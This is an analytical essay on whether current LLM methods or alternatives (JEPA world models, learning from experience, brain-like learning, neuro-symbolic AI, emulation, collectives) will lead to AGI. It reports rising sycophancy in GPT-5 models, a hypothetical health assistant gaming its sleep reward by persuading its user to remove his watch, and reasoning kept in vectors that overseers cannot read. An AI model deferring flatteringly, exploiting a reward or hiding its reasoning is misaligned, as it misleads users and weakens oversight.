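Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is probably the best single piece of evidence for the present route, because the test's designers were looking for weaknesses in current AI and had said beforehand where they expected to find one. Sarma and colleagues had also written, before Astra's release, that strong performance on genuinely new tasks would support the view that present methods are enough. Astra was trained by reinforcement as well as text prediction, and it can reason at length while it plays. People who expect those additions to be enough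 can claim the result as support, but it doesn't show that Chollet was wrong about scaling text prediction alone.

Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, whom OpenAI quotes in its launch announcement, called Astra a "meaningful step change", but ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside a test. A company could also train a model on the public games and thousands of imitations. The model would then be familiar with that type of game, even though the hidden games would be new to it.

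A high score on games also does not establish AGI by OpenAI's definition, which is about economically valuable work. In late October, EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI had not reported a result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of professional tasks.

### What tests may miss

Most tests need answers that someone can mark, while research and management often involve deciding which question to ask and whether an answer is good. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

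This is a serious objection to inferring AGI from test scores, since the agents could do the parts of research that tests measure best and still not produce research that experts would accept. But the study covered only two cases, and both models were older than Astra. Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 shortly before Astra scored 62.7%, so Sol's failure is weak evidence of how long the weakness will last. Repeating the study with each new model would be more informative than another exam. If scores kept rising while experts kept rejecting the work, the case for present methods would be much weaker.

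Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, argues that further training won't remove some faults. He reports that sycophancy, or giving way to a user who is wrong, increased as the GPT-5 line became more capable, and reached 11.4% in GPT-5.1. He proposes a layer around the LLM that checks its reasoning, tracks its commitments and decides when it should refuse to answer. But he also says the path to AGI runs through LLMs, so if he is right, scaling alone will fail but the present route may still succeed. Other critics think no added layer can supply some of the abilities LLMs lack, such as an internal model of the world.

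### Money as evidence

Companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Sarma and colleagues compare this with the about $500 million that Cyc received over a decade. Cyc was the most ambitious single project of the 1980s boom in expert systems, which were programs built from hand-written rules. The companies also know unpublished results, so their spending is more informative than an outsider's opinion.

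But the same companies make many of the boldest predictions about AGI, so their spending is hardly independent confirmation. A company that thinks AGI soon is fairly unlikely may also invest because it fears falling behind. Even a 10% chance could justify the expense if a rival might gain an overwhelming lead. These firms also have few other attractive ways to invest so much money.

The spending is even weaker evidence about the route. Data centres full of AI chips can train almost any neural network, including one that learns without text prediction, and can earn money from customers even if AGI never arrives. An investor who expected a new learning method in 2030 might buy the same chips as one who expected scaling to be enough. The spending mostly shows that companies expect computation to be valuable.

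### Can outsiders still identify the method?

Astra's scores support the case for present methods only if those methods produced them. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that the model combines years of research in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend). This description is consistent with present methods, but it is too general to rule out a substantial change in how the model learns. More detail was available in 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues could still print a table of the largest language models with each one's parameter count and amount of training text.

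Outsiders can get some clues from Astra's behaviour. They can read the notes it writes during a game and see how its score changes when it has more time to reason. But ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that the second harness preserves. If that reasoning consisted of vectors, as Agent-3's does in AI 2027, outsiders might not be able to tell it from hidden text.

Outsiders learn more when another company reproduces a method and publishes it. DeepSeek did this with R1, showing that reinforcement learning on top of an LLM could produce results similar to o1's. Without a published equivalent of Astra, outsiders have to rely largely on OpenAI's description. They could keep attributing progress to scaling for some time after a company had changed its learning method.

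## The case for a different method that already has advocates

Some researchers think LLMs lack an ability that more computation, training and tools will never supply. Each proposes a named alternative, meaning a different route that already has advocates and a research programme. All these proposals face the same reply, which is that the leading companies will adopt any idea that works. Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI, argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that these companies have no reason to gamble on a new method while LLMs still improve with more computation. If that improvement stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies tried existing proposals, after which progress would resume from where it had stopped.

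He may well be right about what the companies would do, but the advocates could still be right. Most of them claim that LLMs lack something and that developers will therefore have to build AGI on something else. A company could confirm the first claim and refute the second by adding the missing part to an LLM. The test applied to the reasoning models also works here: what would happen if developers removed one of the parts? If the system would still work without text prediction but not without the new method, the advocate was right about the route, even if OpenAI built the system. If it needs both, the advocate found a real gap, but developers filled it without leaving the present route.

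### LeCun's world models

People can tell without words what will happen if they nudge a cup near the edge of a table. LeCun thinks text contains too little of this kind of knowledge for a system that learns mainly from text to ever plan well in the physical world. He proposes giving AI a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun left Meta to build world models at his new company, AMI Labs, and that he regards LLMs as a dead end.

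The obvious way to train a world model is to show a network a video and have it predict the next frame. But much of a frame is detail that nobody could predict or would want to, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. A network that has to get every pixel right will spend a lot of its effort on leaves. In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of the next frame instead. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) describes a version for robots, which works like this:

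1. A network, the encoder, turns what the robot currently observes into an embedding, a list of numbers that should keep what matters and drop the rest.
2. A second network, the predictor, takes this embedding and a possible action, and produces the embedding it expects after the action.
3. The encoder turns what the robot actually observes afterwards into another embedding.
4. Training changes both networks to reduce the mismatch between the expected embedding and the actual one.

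In symbols, training minimises the average of

‖P(E(o₁), a) − E(o₂)‖² + λR(E)

E is the encoder, P is the predictor, o₁ and o₂ are the observations before and after, and a is the action in coded form. The first term is the squared distance between the prediction and the outcome. With that term alone, the encoder could turn every image into the same list of numbers, and the predictor would always be right without having learned anything. Researchers call this collapse, and *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes existing JEPA methods as highly prone to it. R is a penalty that discourages collapse, and λ sets its weight.

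The robot chooses its actions using an embedding of its goal, which can come from a photograph of a cup on a shelf, for example. The predictor estimates the result of one action, uses that estimate as the starting point for the next, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. The planner compares many such sequences and picks one that is predicted to end close to the goal, without the system having to produce a picture or a sentence.

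The best-known result comes from V-JEPA 2 (2025), which LeCun's former colleagues at Meta trained on over a million hours of internet video. They then trained it on a small amount of unlabelled robot data, and it could plan a robot arm's movements towards a goal image without training on the particular task, according to *RoboJEPA* (2026). *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that planning in embeddings took about 16 seconds per action, against about four minutes for a comparable system that generated pixels. The much smaller LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth as many as GPT-3. It performs competitively on simple control tasks and plans up to 48 times faster than world models that rely on large pretrained networks.

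These are good results for robotics, but they are a long way from general intelligence. Sixteen seconds is still a long time to plan an arm movement. The standard predictor also produces a single future, even though a nudged cup might or might not fall. *From Generation to Simulation* describes a version that represents several possible futures, but its developers have verified it only in theory and in toy experiments. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May supported JEPA's choice of what to predict, but also showed that current models remain brittle.

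If LeCun is right, world models should keep improving as developers scale them, and LLMs should stall on tasks that require predicting the consequences of actions. It is too early to judge the first prediction. *RoboJEPA*, from October 2026, trains its predictor on a large mixture of robot demonstrations, but the earlier scaling study it cites used smaller models and less data, and world models do not yet have a record comparable to that of LLMs. The second prediction looks weaker than it did a year ago, because GPT-6 Astra did well at the ARC-AGI-3 games, which require a player to predict what its moves will do. LeCun could fairly reply that a grid of coloured squares is much simpler than a kitchen. A robot that ran on an LLM and could cope with an unfamiliar kitchen would be better evidence against him.

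Developers have already begun adding JEPA to existing models. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes plugging a trained JEPA encoder into a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and instructions into a robot's movements. JEPA is one component of that system, so its success would show only that LeCun had found a good way to represent video. He would be right about the route if the predictor did the planning and the language model just turned the results into words.

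Chang doubts that a world model would fill the most important gap. It would add knowledge of how things behave, but something else would still have to decide what counts as evidence and when to stop thinking. LeCun's design, however, includes a planner that compares outcomes with a goal, so the objection applies mainly to problems where nobody can supply a picture of the goal.

### Do small errors ruin long answers?

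LeCun has also argued, in talks since 2023, that LLMs are bound to become unreliable as their answers get longer. An LLM writes one word-piece at a time. Suppose that each piece has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n pieces is still correct is then

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each step has a 1% chance of error, a 100-step answer has about a 37% chance of staying correct (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 1,000 steps, the chance is about one in 23,000. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

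The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent. Suppose a model makes no errors on 90% of questions and errs at 10% of steps on the rest. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but about 90% of its 100-step answers are correct because all its errors fall on the other 10% of questions. Real errors probably cluster in a similar way, since some questions are harder than others.

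The formula also assumes that errors are never corrected. Suppose a model goes off course at 1% of steps, but then has some chance of recovering at each later step.

| Chance of recovering at each step | On course after 100 steps | On course after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 5% | 83% | 83% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% |

If a model has even a small chance of recovering from an error, the share of answers still on course no longer falls exponentially toward zero. For long answers, it settles at r / (r + e), where r is the chance of recovering at each step and e is the chance of making an error, so additional length hardly changes it.

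The formula could still hold if e counted only the errors that a model never recovers from, but then there is no reason to put e at 1%. A model that gets half its answers right after writing 10,000 pieces makes such errors at an average rate of about 0.007% per piece. Reasoning models write at great length and generally do better when they can think for longer, which would be very strange if every extra step carried a fixed risk of an unrecoverable error.

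The argument still has some merit. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that METR's results roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute that a task would take a person. If so, a model that completes half of all four-hour tasks will complete only a quarter of eight-hour tasks, as LeCun's formula implies. But the time horizon METR measured grew about sixtyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the failure rate per minute fell by the same factor without the major redesign LeCun had thought necessary.

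The objection also applies to JEPA. When it is used to plan many steps ahead, it bases later predictions on earlier ones, so mistakes can build up. The usual remedy is to take one action, observe the result and plan again. An LLM does much the same when it runs its program, reads the error message and tries again.

### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, see a different gap in LLMs. LLMs learn from human writing, which shows what a person would say in a situation but often not what would happen next, and which contains only what people already know. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton argue that such text is running out in fields such as mathematics and coding, and that further progress needs data that a system produces by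 acting.

Advocates of this method want agents that act, observe the results and keep learning for months or years, instead of answering one question at a time. An agent's reward would come from the world rather than from a person's opinion of its answer. A health assistant, for example, might get its reward from a user's heart rate and sleep over many months. If its advice worked, it might never have to justify that advice to a human grader.

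Go is their best precedent. AlphaGo first learned from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random play, learned only by playing against itself, and beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. It also found moves that human players had not considered. If Sutton and Silver are right, systems that learn by acting should overtake systems that learn mostly from people outside games too, and human data should matter less and less.

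By late 2026 the evidence for half of this case is strong, since much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from reinforcement learning. DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more, using a program that checked whether each step was valid. But both AlphaProof and the reasoning models started from human data, and the reasoning models would hardly work without it. No general system has yet discarded the human examples and got better, as AlphaGo Zero did.

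One reason is that the rules of Go determine exactly who won, and a program can play millions of quick games. A manager may wait a year to find out whether a decision was good, and even then may not be able to separate its effects from those of other decisions. Real-world rewards are also easier to exploit than a score in Go. The health assistant could improve its user's recorded sleep by persuading him to take off his watch on bad nights.

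The present route has adopted more of this programme than of any other, and AI 2027 expects this to continue, with Agent-2 learning almost continuously by reinforcement. Whether that would prove Sutton right depends on whether training on text is still necessary. If a system that began from random weights could eventually catch up, then experience would be the route to AGI, and text would only save developers time at the start. If systems made no progress without text, then the method would need both text and experience, and Sutton and Silver would have identified the better half of it.

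### Byrnes on brain-like learning

Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera and a physicist by training, thinks AGI will, like the human brain, keep changing its own weights as it learns. This continual learning, as he means it, demands more than remembering a conversation. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* gives the example of a 15-year-old who spends 20 years becoming a world expert. No set of notes could give the 15-year-old the same ability, because the expert has new ways of thinking as well as more facts.

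The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sees this kind of gap in how companies use AI. People often explain slow adoption by saying that the economy takes time to absorb a new technology, but *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) blames missing abilities, and quotes Byrnes's comparison with skilled immigrants, who find useful work almost at once. (Patel still expects AGI within a decade or two.)

Byrnes thinks an LLM could not learn how to learn by imitating people who do it. In his example, a transformer watches another program learn an Atari game over a million rounds, from random moves to expert play. The transformer learns to predict each next move, and then its developers freeze its weights. To imitate the other program from start to finish, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of a million changes to that program's weights without changing any of its own. It would need to contain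 a working copy of a quite different learning algorithm, which he considers hopeless in practice. The only realistic way to find out what a million rounds of learning produce is to run them. A developer who does that is running the learning algorithm itself, so the learning no longer comes from imitation.

Byrnes proposes training an LLM on text that contains no linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) or anything that depends on it, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context window, the text it can see while answering. He predicts that the model would fail at difficult questions that the books did not directly answer. A person could answer them after some weeks, because she would come to understand the early chapters and could then make sense of the later ones.

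A commenter replied that the model could write notes for itself. Once it had worked out what a matrix is, for example, it could write a good explanation and build on that. Byrnes answered that the notes would only be more textbook for the model to read. A transformer processes each word-piece through a fixed number of layers, and the results of the late layers can get back to the early ones only through the text the model writes. So each time it writes a new word-piece, it has to make sense of all the unfamiliar ideas within the same limited number of layers. Some ideas depend on so many others that the model would run out of layers.

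The commenter conceded that current models would fail the test but thought future ones might pass, because reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations it can absorb quickly, for example by using analogies with familiar things. Whether this would work seems to be the crux, but nobody has run the experiment, and the available evidence doesn't settle it. Chang gave leading LLMs two worked examples in which a minus sign meant addition, and every model he tested then answered "8 − 3" with 11. So a little text can immediately change how a model answers, but these models already had the concept of addition. Byrnes would say the same about Astra's success at unfamiliar games, where the rules were new but the ideas behind them, such as walls and keys, probably weren't.

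His conclusion also doesn't rule out a program that collects an LLM's experiences and regularly retrains the weights on them. Another commenter pointed to Doc-to-LoRA, a system from Sakana AI that trains one network to turn a document into weight changes for another almost instantly. Byrnes doesn't count this as the open-ended learning he has in mind. The known obstacle for such programs is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while it learns a new one. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* notes that the network usually has enough capacity for both skills, since it can often learn both if it trains on them together. That makes the problem look more like a fault in the training method, which developers might fix.

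If developers did fix the problem by retraining LLMs, Byrnes would be right that imitation was not enough, but wrong that LLMs will never scale to superintelligence, whatever developers add to them. He would be right about the route only if the new learning algorithm could reach AGI from random weights, as a baby's brain more or less does. The commenter also raised a third possibility, that AI research may not need any concepts as new as linear algebra once was. LLMs could then automate the research before anyone solved continual learning, much as AI 2027 describes.

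### Why Byrnes expects a small group to succeed suddenly

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that LLMs lack. His evidence comes from the human brain, whose design can't be very complicated because the genome is small. Evolution also had little time to change that design after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet it lets people farm, do physics and run companies, none of which it evolved for. He thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less a single learning algorithm that nobody yet understands.

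From this he estimates that human-level AGI might need only about one gaming graphics card, even for training. He expects it to take a thousandth of the computation that developers used for LLMs in 2022. If he means GPT-4, that would be about 2 × 10²² operations, a fifteenth of what GPT-3 took. He thinks that once the new method does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take 0–30 person-years of research and at most two years. By his account, the corresponding figure in AI 2027 is millions of person-years. He tends to guess that the new method will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but he admits that nobody knows.

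He expects little in between because a brain-like system would have to work everything out from the beginning, whereas LLMs became useful early by imitating human text. For a long time it would be worse than an LLM at everything people pay for, so hardly anyone would notice it. By the time it could do useful intellectual work, it would already have the ability that matters most, which is figuring things out, and more neurons or faster hardware would make it more capable than us. If he is right, the warning time between specialists seeing that a route will win and its first decisive success could be close to zero.

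One commenter on the post accepts that a new method may come but argues that it wouldn't come suddenly. Researchers would find a weak version of the algorithm before a good one, and could make up for its faults with huge amounts of computation. They would also combine it with LLMs. The commenter expects somebody with a large cluster to have automated big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. A simple core doesn't guarantee quick development either. Someone could explain the core of modern LLMs in about 30 pages, but developing them took many years of research.

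The commenter also uses AlphaGo Zero to estimate that going from a skilled human level to far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. This is not a strong objection to Byrnes, because if he is right about the gaming card, a small company could still afford 300 of them. The argument about weak versions is stronger. A useful weak version would attract money and attention, so the development that followed would be gradual and large in scale.

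Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare. His view is also hard to test in advance, since he expects the winning method to look unimpressive until shortly before it succeeds. We would expect to see no impressive brain-like systems in 2026 whether he is right or wrong. It is easier to check his prediction that LLMs will never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. He says we will probably find out quite soon.

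### Marcus and the return of symbols

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks are poor at applying a rule beyond the examples they learned it from. In one of his early demonstrations, he trained a network to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which end in 0. When given an odd number, the network still put a 0 at the end, because none of its training examples had a 1 there. A person would see that the rule was to copy the input. A symbolic program can also copy odd numbers correctly, because the instruction "output x" works for every x.

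In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus answers his own question with "Probably so". His remedy is neuro-symbolic AI, which keeps neural networks for recognising patterns and adds a symbolic part that stores facts and applies rules exactly. Alexander uses a family tree to compare the two best-known sceptics. LeCun would move away from LLMs but stay within deep learning, whereas Marcus would combine deep learning with something from outside it.

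If Marcus is right, LLMs should keep making errors on unfamiliar problems however large they become, and hybrids should do better where exact rules matter. Hybrids have a good record so far. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which solved olympiad geometry problems in 2024, used a language model to suggest extra points and lines and a symbolic program to deduce what followed from them. AlphaProof relies on a symbolic checker. World-model researchers are trying hybrids too. *Vision-Predictor-Action* proposes a neuro-symbolic JEPA, and *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* combines learned and symbolic descriptions to plan long tasks.

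Marcus's prediction about pure networks has done less well. The notation Astra invented for the ARC-AGI-3 games was a system of symbols, though its developers hadn't given it a symbolic reasoner. Marcus may be right that AGI needs symbols, but if networks can learn to work with them on paper, as people do, he may be wrong that somebody has to build them in.

The present route already includes part of Marcus's idea, because developers let LLMs write and run code. That hardly counts as a victory for neuro-symbolic AI, since the LLM still does most of the thinking, like a person using a calculator. In AlphaGeometry, by contrast, the symbolic program does the deducing, and the system would be of little use without it. Marcus could claim that AGI came by his route if its symbolic part were that central to most mental work. Geometry is an easy case because its rules are exact and complete. Nobody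 has written down the rules for running a hospital, and doing so would probably be very hard, given that Cyc's developers spent nearly forty years writing out common sense by hand.

### Copying a brain

Brain emulation requires no theory of intelligence. Researchers would preserve a brain, image it finely enough to see every connection, trace the connections with software, and simulate the result. In 2024 a large collaboration published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many.

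A wiring diagram is also only part of what a simulation needs. It shows which neurons connect, but it doesn't fully show how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience. The wiring of a roundworm with only 302 neurons was published in 1986, and researchers still can't reproduce all of the worm's behaviour from it. If this route were going to produce advanced AI first, we should expect to see convincing simulations of worms, flies and mice beforehand, so we would probably have a good deal of warning.

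AI companies could speed this up, because neural networks already do much of the tracing. But even if an LLM ran the whole project, the resulting system would not be based on text prediction, so its success would still count as a different route. Byrnes's proposal is less demanding than emulation because it requires only the brain's learning algorithm, not a copy of any particular person's connections.

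### Many limited systems working together

In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) suggests that AGI might be an archipelago of experts rather than a single system, with millions of specialised modules that are each very good at one thing and have few connections between them. He is replying to researchers who think real intelligence finds a few deep principles and applies them widely. He argues that people rarely do this. In one experiment, participants read a story about a general who splits his army to attack a fortress from several sides, then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. Until the experimenters told them to use the story as a hint, only 3 out of 15 solved it by sending weak rays from several directions.

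Human experts are narrow too. Surgeons' experience with real operations didn't predict how well they did on a simulator, and chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering a board when the pieces are placed at random. Kilov concludes that if we call people intelligent, we should also call a large enough collection of narrow systems intelligent.

This is a good argument about what should count as AGI, but it gives less reason to expect that anyone will build AGI this way. Somebody would have to make a module for each new job, whereas a person can usually learn a skill they lack. An archipelago of modules could therefore do enough valuable work to meet OpenAI's definition of AGI without meeting Chollet's definition of intelligence.

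Chang focuses more on what connects the parts. His coordination layer would run a debate among several LLMs, adjust how strongly they challenge each other, and let the group undo mistakes. Fletcher and Khan go further and ask which combination of models, tools, institutions and incentives could produce general intelligence. If these views are right, groups of systems should be able to do things that the best single model cannot, even when it is given the same amount of computation. The amounts need to be equal because running ten copies of a model takes ten times as much computation as running one.

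This idea fits easily within present methods. AI 2027 already has 200,000 copies of Agent-3 working together, and doesn't treat that as a departure from those methods. Advocates of a collective route could fairly claim to have a different method if each member stayed limited and the general ability came from how the members were organised. If every member were already close to AGI, organising them would be a way of using AGI, and the route to AGI would be how developers trained the members.

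### Money and people behind the alternatives

Investors have put large sums into some of these programmes. AMI Labs, which LeCun started after leaving Meta in late 2025, has $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times. Its co-founder Michael Rabbat said in September 2026 that it was still doing research and had no products to announce, according to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*. The company has begun to explore manufacturing and biomedicine. Silver left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence to work on learning from experience.

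World Labs, which the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li founded in 2024, has gone furthest commercially. Investors valued it at about $5 billion early in 2026, and the chip maker AMD has since agreed to buy it for $8.2 billion in shares, according to InfoCity's *AMD приобретает разработчика искусственного интеллекта World Labs за $8,2 млрд* (2026). If regulators approve, Li will become AMD's chief scientist and bring her research team. But World Labs turns images and video into explorable three-dimensional scenes, whereas JEPA was designed largely to avoid generating pictures, so some of the money for "world models" is going to methods other than LeCun's. AMD also hopes the team will help it design better chips, which would be useful whichever method succeeds.

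Some researchers are also moving away from LLMs. Associated Press' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, who was in his eighth year of studying LLMs when he began to feel he had reached a dead end. People who leave a field after eight years know its weaknesses well, but so do the many who stay, whose decisions don't get news coverage.

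These investments are still small. The $1.03 billion behind AMI Labs is about a third of one per cent of what the largest technology companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. If an alternative needs as much computation as LLMs do, its advocates will probably have to join a large company or persuade one to copy them, which would make Alexander's prediction of absorption much more likely to come true. Secrecy might delay absorption. Cadena 3 suggests that world-model companies stay quiet partly because a visible success would attract competitors. If Byrnes is right, funding matters much less, because a group that needed a few graphics cards and 30 person-years of work would have no reason to raise a billion dollars or to tell anyone what it was doing.

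## The case that the decisive method is on nobody's list

Byrnes's proposal, the brain's learning algorithm, is a place to look rather than a finished method. Some researchers go further and doubt that anyone is looking in the right place. They expect AGI to come by a route that no forecaster has proposed.

Nobody can defend this view by describing the method, because that would put it on the list. The arguments for it therefore come mostly from philosophy and psychology rather than from AI.

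### Popper on future knowledge

Karl Popper gave the most general argument in his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against the idea that history follows laws that let us predict it. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what we will come to know. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history in this way, at least as far as it depends on new knowledge.

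The claim about knowledge is closer to a point of logic than to pessimism about forecasters. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated it with someone in the Stone Age who predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. When a friend asks what a wheel is, the forecaster has to describe one, and in doing so invents it. In the same way, anyone who could write down in 2026 the learning algorithm that researchers will discover in 2035 would already have discovered it.

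This rules out forecasting what will be discovered, but not forecasting that a discovery will happen. Mathematicians can be very confident that someone will find a prime larger than any now known, but anyone who could name it would already have found it. Popper himself accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under given conditions.

Some of a discovery's effects are predictable too, if they follow from what it does rather than from how it works. A cheap drug that cures malaria will reduce deaths whatever its ingredients, but nobody can predict its side effects without knowing them. Companies would likewise use AGI for office work however it learned, because the ability to do such work is part of the definition. But engineers could read and check its reasoning only if it reasoned in words, and the number of companies able to build it would depend on how much computation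 the method needed. *AI 2027* predicts only what a discovery will do when it says that Agent-4 will use new algorithms that need much less data, without saying what they are.

Popper's argument also leaves open whether AGI needs a new discovery. If larger models and ordinary engineering are enough, people may already know enough to describe the route. The argument doesn't apply to the named alternatives either, since LeCun has already described JEPA and anyone can predict that it will win. Popper explains why every forecast would miss a route that depends on a future discovery, but gives no reason to think that such a route is likely.

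### Stanford's unconceived alternatives

Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, tried to supply such a reason from history in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals, much as a detective might clear four of five suspects and accuse the fifth. This works only if the true theory, like the murderer, was among the candidates. Konstantinou (2022) calls this reasoning eliminative inference in a seminar handout on the book, *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*, and traces the worry about it to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked whether we can ever dare to say that no other hypothesis is imaginable.

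Stanford's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In the past, scientists repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of.
2. Later scientists replaced it with a theory that the earlier evidence had supported about equally well, but that nobody had conceived at the time.
3. Today's scientists are in much the same position.
4. So there are probably serious alternatives to today's theories that nobody has yet conceived.

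Heredity is one of Stanford's main cases. Darwin thought that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and carry the parent's features to the child. A child might instead resemble a parent because both grew from the same line of inherited material. According to Stanford, this idea never occurred to Darwin.

*Thinning the Jungle of “Unconceived Alternatives”* (2025) describes the induction as covering all domains and periods of science, and critics doubt that such different cases belong together. Sample, in *Stanford’s Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, reports the critics' claim that past scientists' circumstances explain why they failed to think of their successors' theories. If so, scientists in better circumstances might not fail in the same way. AI research has some advantages, since thousands of people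 are looking for better learning methods and can try an idea in days. But most of them have similar training, so a tenfold increase in researchers probably doesn't bring ten times as many different ideas.

Another reply is that much of an old theory often survives in its replacement, so people who fail to foresee the new theory may still have been right about a good deal. An unlisted route to AGI might likewise keep neural networks and even some training on text. A forecaster who had predicted "an LLM with something added" would then have got most of the route right.

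Mizrahi (2016), in *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections*, applies Stanford's argument to philosophy. Philosophers have often failed to think of serious objections to their own positions. By Stanford's reasoning, he and his allies have probably missed some too, so we shouldn't believe their conclusion either. This makes the induction hard to confine to one side of a dispute, though it doesn't show that current scientific theories are true. Similarly, if AI researchers usually overlook important possibilities, then critics who say LLMs can never learn continually have probably overlooked some ways in which they could. An idea on nobody's list might be what makes the present route work.

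### Why a method differs from a theory

Stanford's argument applies differently to engineering methods, because more than one method can work. If the correct theory is one that nobody has conceived, an accepted theory that contradicts it is wrong. But a known method can work even if there is another that nobody has conceived. For example, people can cross a river by a bridge or a tunnel, and the bridge still works if there is a third way to cross that nobody has considered.

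For an unlisted method to be decisive, someone must therefore find it, make it work and reach AGI with it before anyone gets there by a listed method. Stanford's replacement theories sometimes took decades to appear. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 leaves about two years for an unlisted method to appear and get there first, while someone who expects it in 2047 leaves about twenty. The argument should worry the second forecaster much more, unless AI systems start finding new methods far faster than people do.

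In one respect, though, AI forecasters are worse off than the scientists in Stanford's examples. An accepted theory already explains a lot of evidence, whereas no method has yet produced AGI by a demanding definition. Every method on the list might fail, and AGI would then have to come from something else if it arrived at all.

Sceptics of LLMs can make the detective's mistake as easily as enthusiasts. Suppose someone becomes convinced that LLMs will never plan well in the physical world, and so shifts all their probability from LLMs to JEPA. That would be right only if JEPA were the only other candidate. Some of the probability should go to the other named alternatives, and some to methods that nobody has described.

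### What the black swan argument adds

Europeans assumed that all swans were white until explorers saw black ones in Australia in 1697. In his 2007 book *The Black Swan*, Nassim Nicholas Taleb uses the name for an event that is rare, has an extreme impact and seems predictable only in hindsight. People who apply the idea to AGI point out that a few research results matter far more than all the rest, and that one person or a small group could produce the next one. If so, the usual pace of progress is little help in predicting the largest advance to come.

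AGI itself is a poor example of a black swan because so many people already expect it; only the route to it could be one. Research results vary greatly in importance, which suggests that a breakthrough could be enormous, but LeCun's team or OpenAI might make it by a route already on the list. Calling an unlisted route a black swan doesn't make it more probable either, because Taleb defines such events as rare.

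If an unlisted method succeeded, people would soon find an old paper that hinted at it and say the experts should have known. People have probably done the same with earlier technologies, so past surprises now look smaller than they were.

It also shifts attention from how likely a surprise is to how much it would matter. A 5% chance that safety researchers have spent ten years studying the wrong kind of system would justify some expense, even though most people sensibly ignore a 5% chance of rain. Taleb advises becoming more resilient to such events instead of trying to predict them.

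### The car that won't start

Someone who accepts that a list is incomplete still has to decide how much probability to leave for what is missing. Psychologists have found that people usually leave too little. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, asked people why a car might fail to start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts possible failures into branches. The full tree for the car had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems".

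The researchers showed one group of students the full tree and two other groups a tree with three branches missing. Every student estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. Those with a shortened tree should have moved the missing branches' share to "all other problems", especially since the researchers had told participants that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results, including those from a repeat with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience.

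| Participants and missing branches | Number of people (full tree / shortened tree) | "Other" with full tree | "Other" with shortened tree | "Other" if fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition and mischief missing | 93 / 29 | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students; battery, fuel and engine missing | 93 / 26 | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition and mischief missing | 13 / 16 | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

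Students with the full tree attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief. When those branches were missing, "other" rose by only 6.2 percentage points, about a sixth of what it should have gained. Most of the rest went to causes that were still listed. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%.

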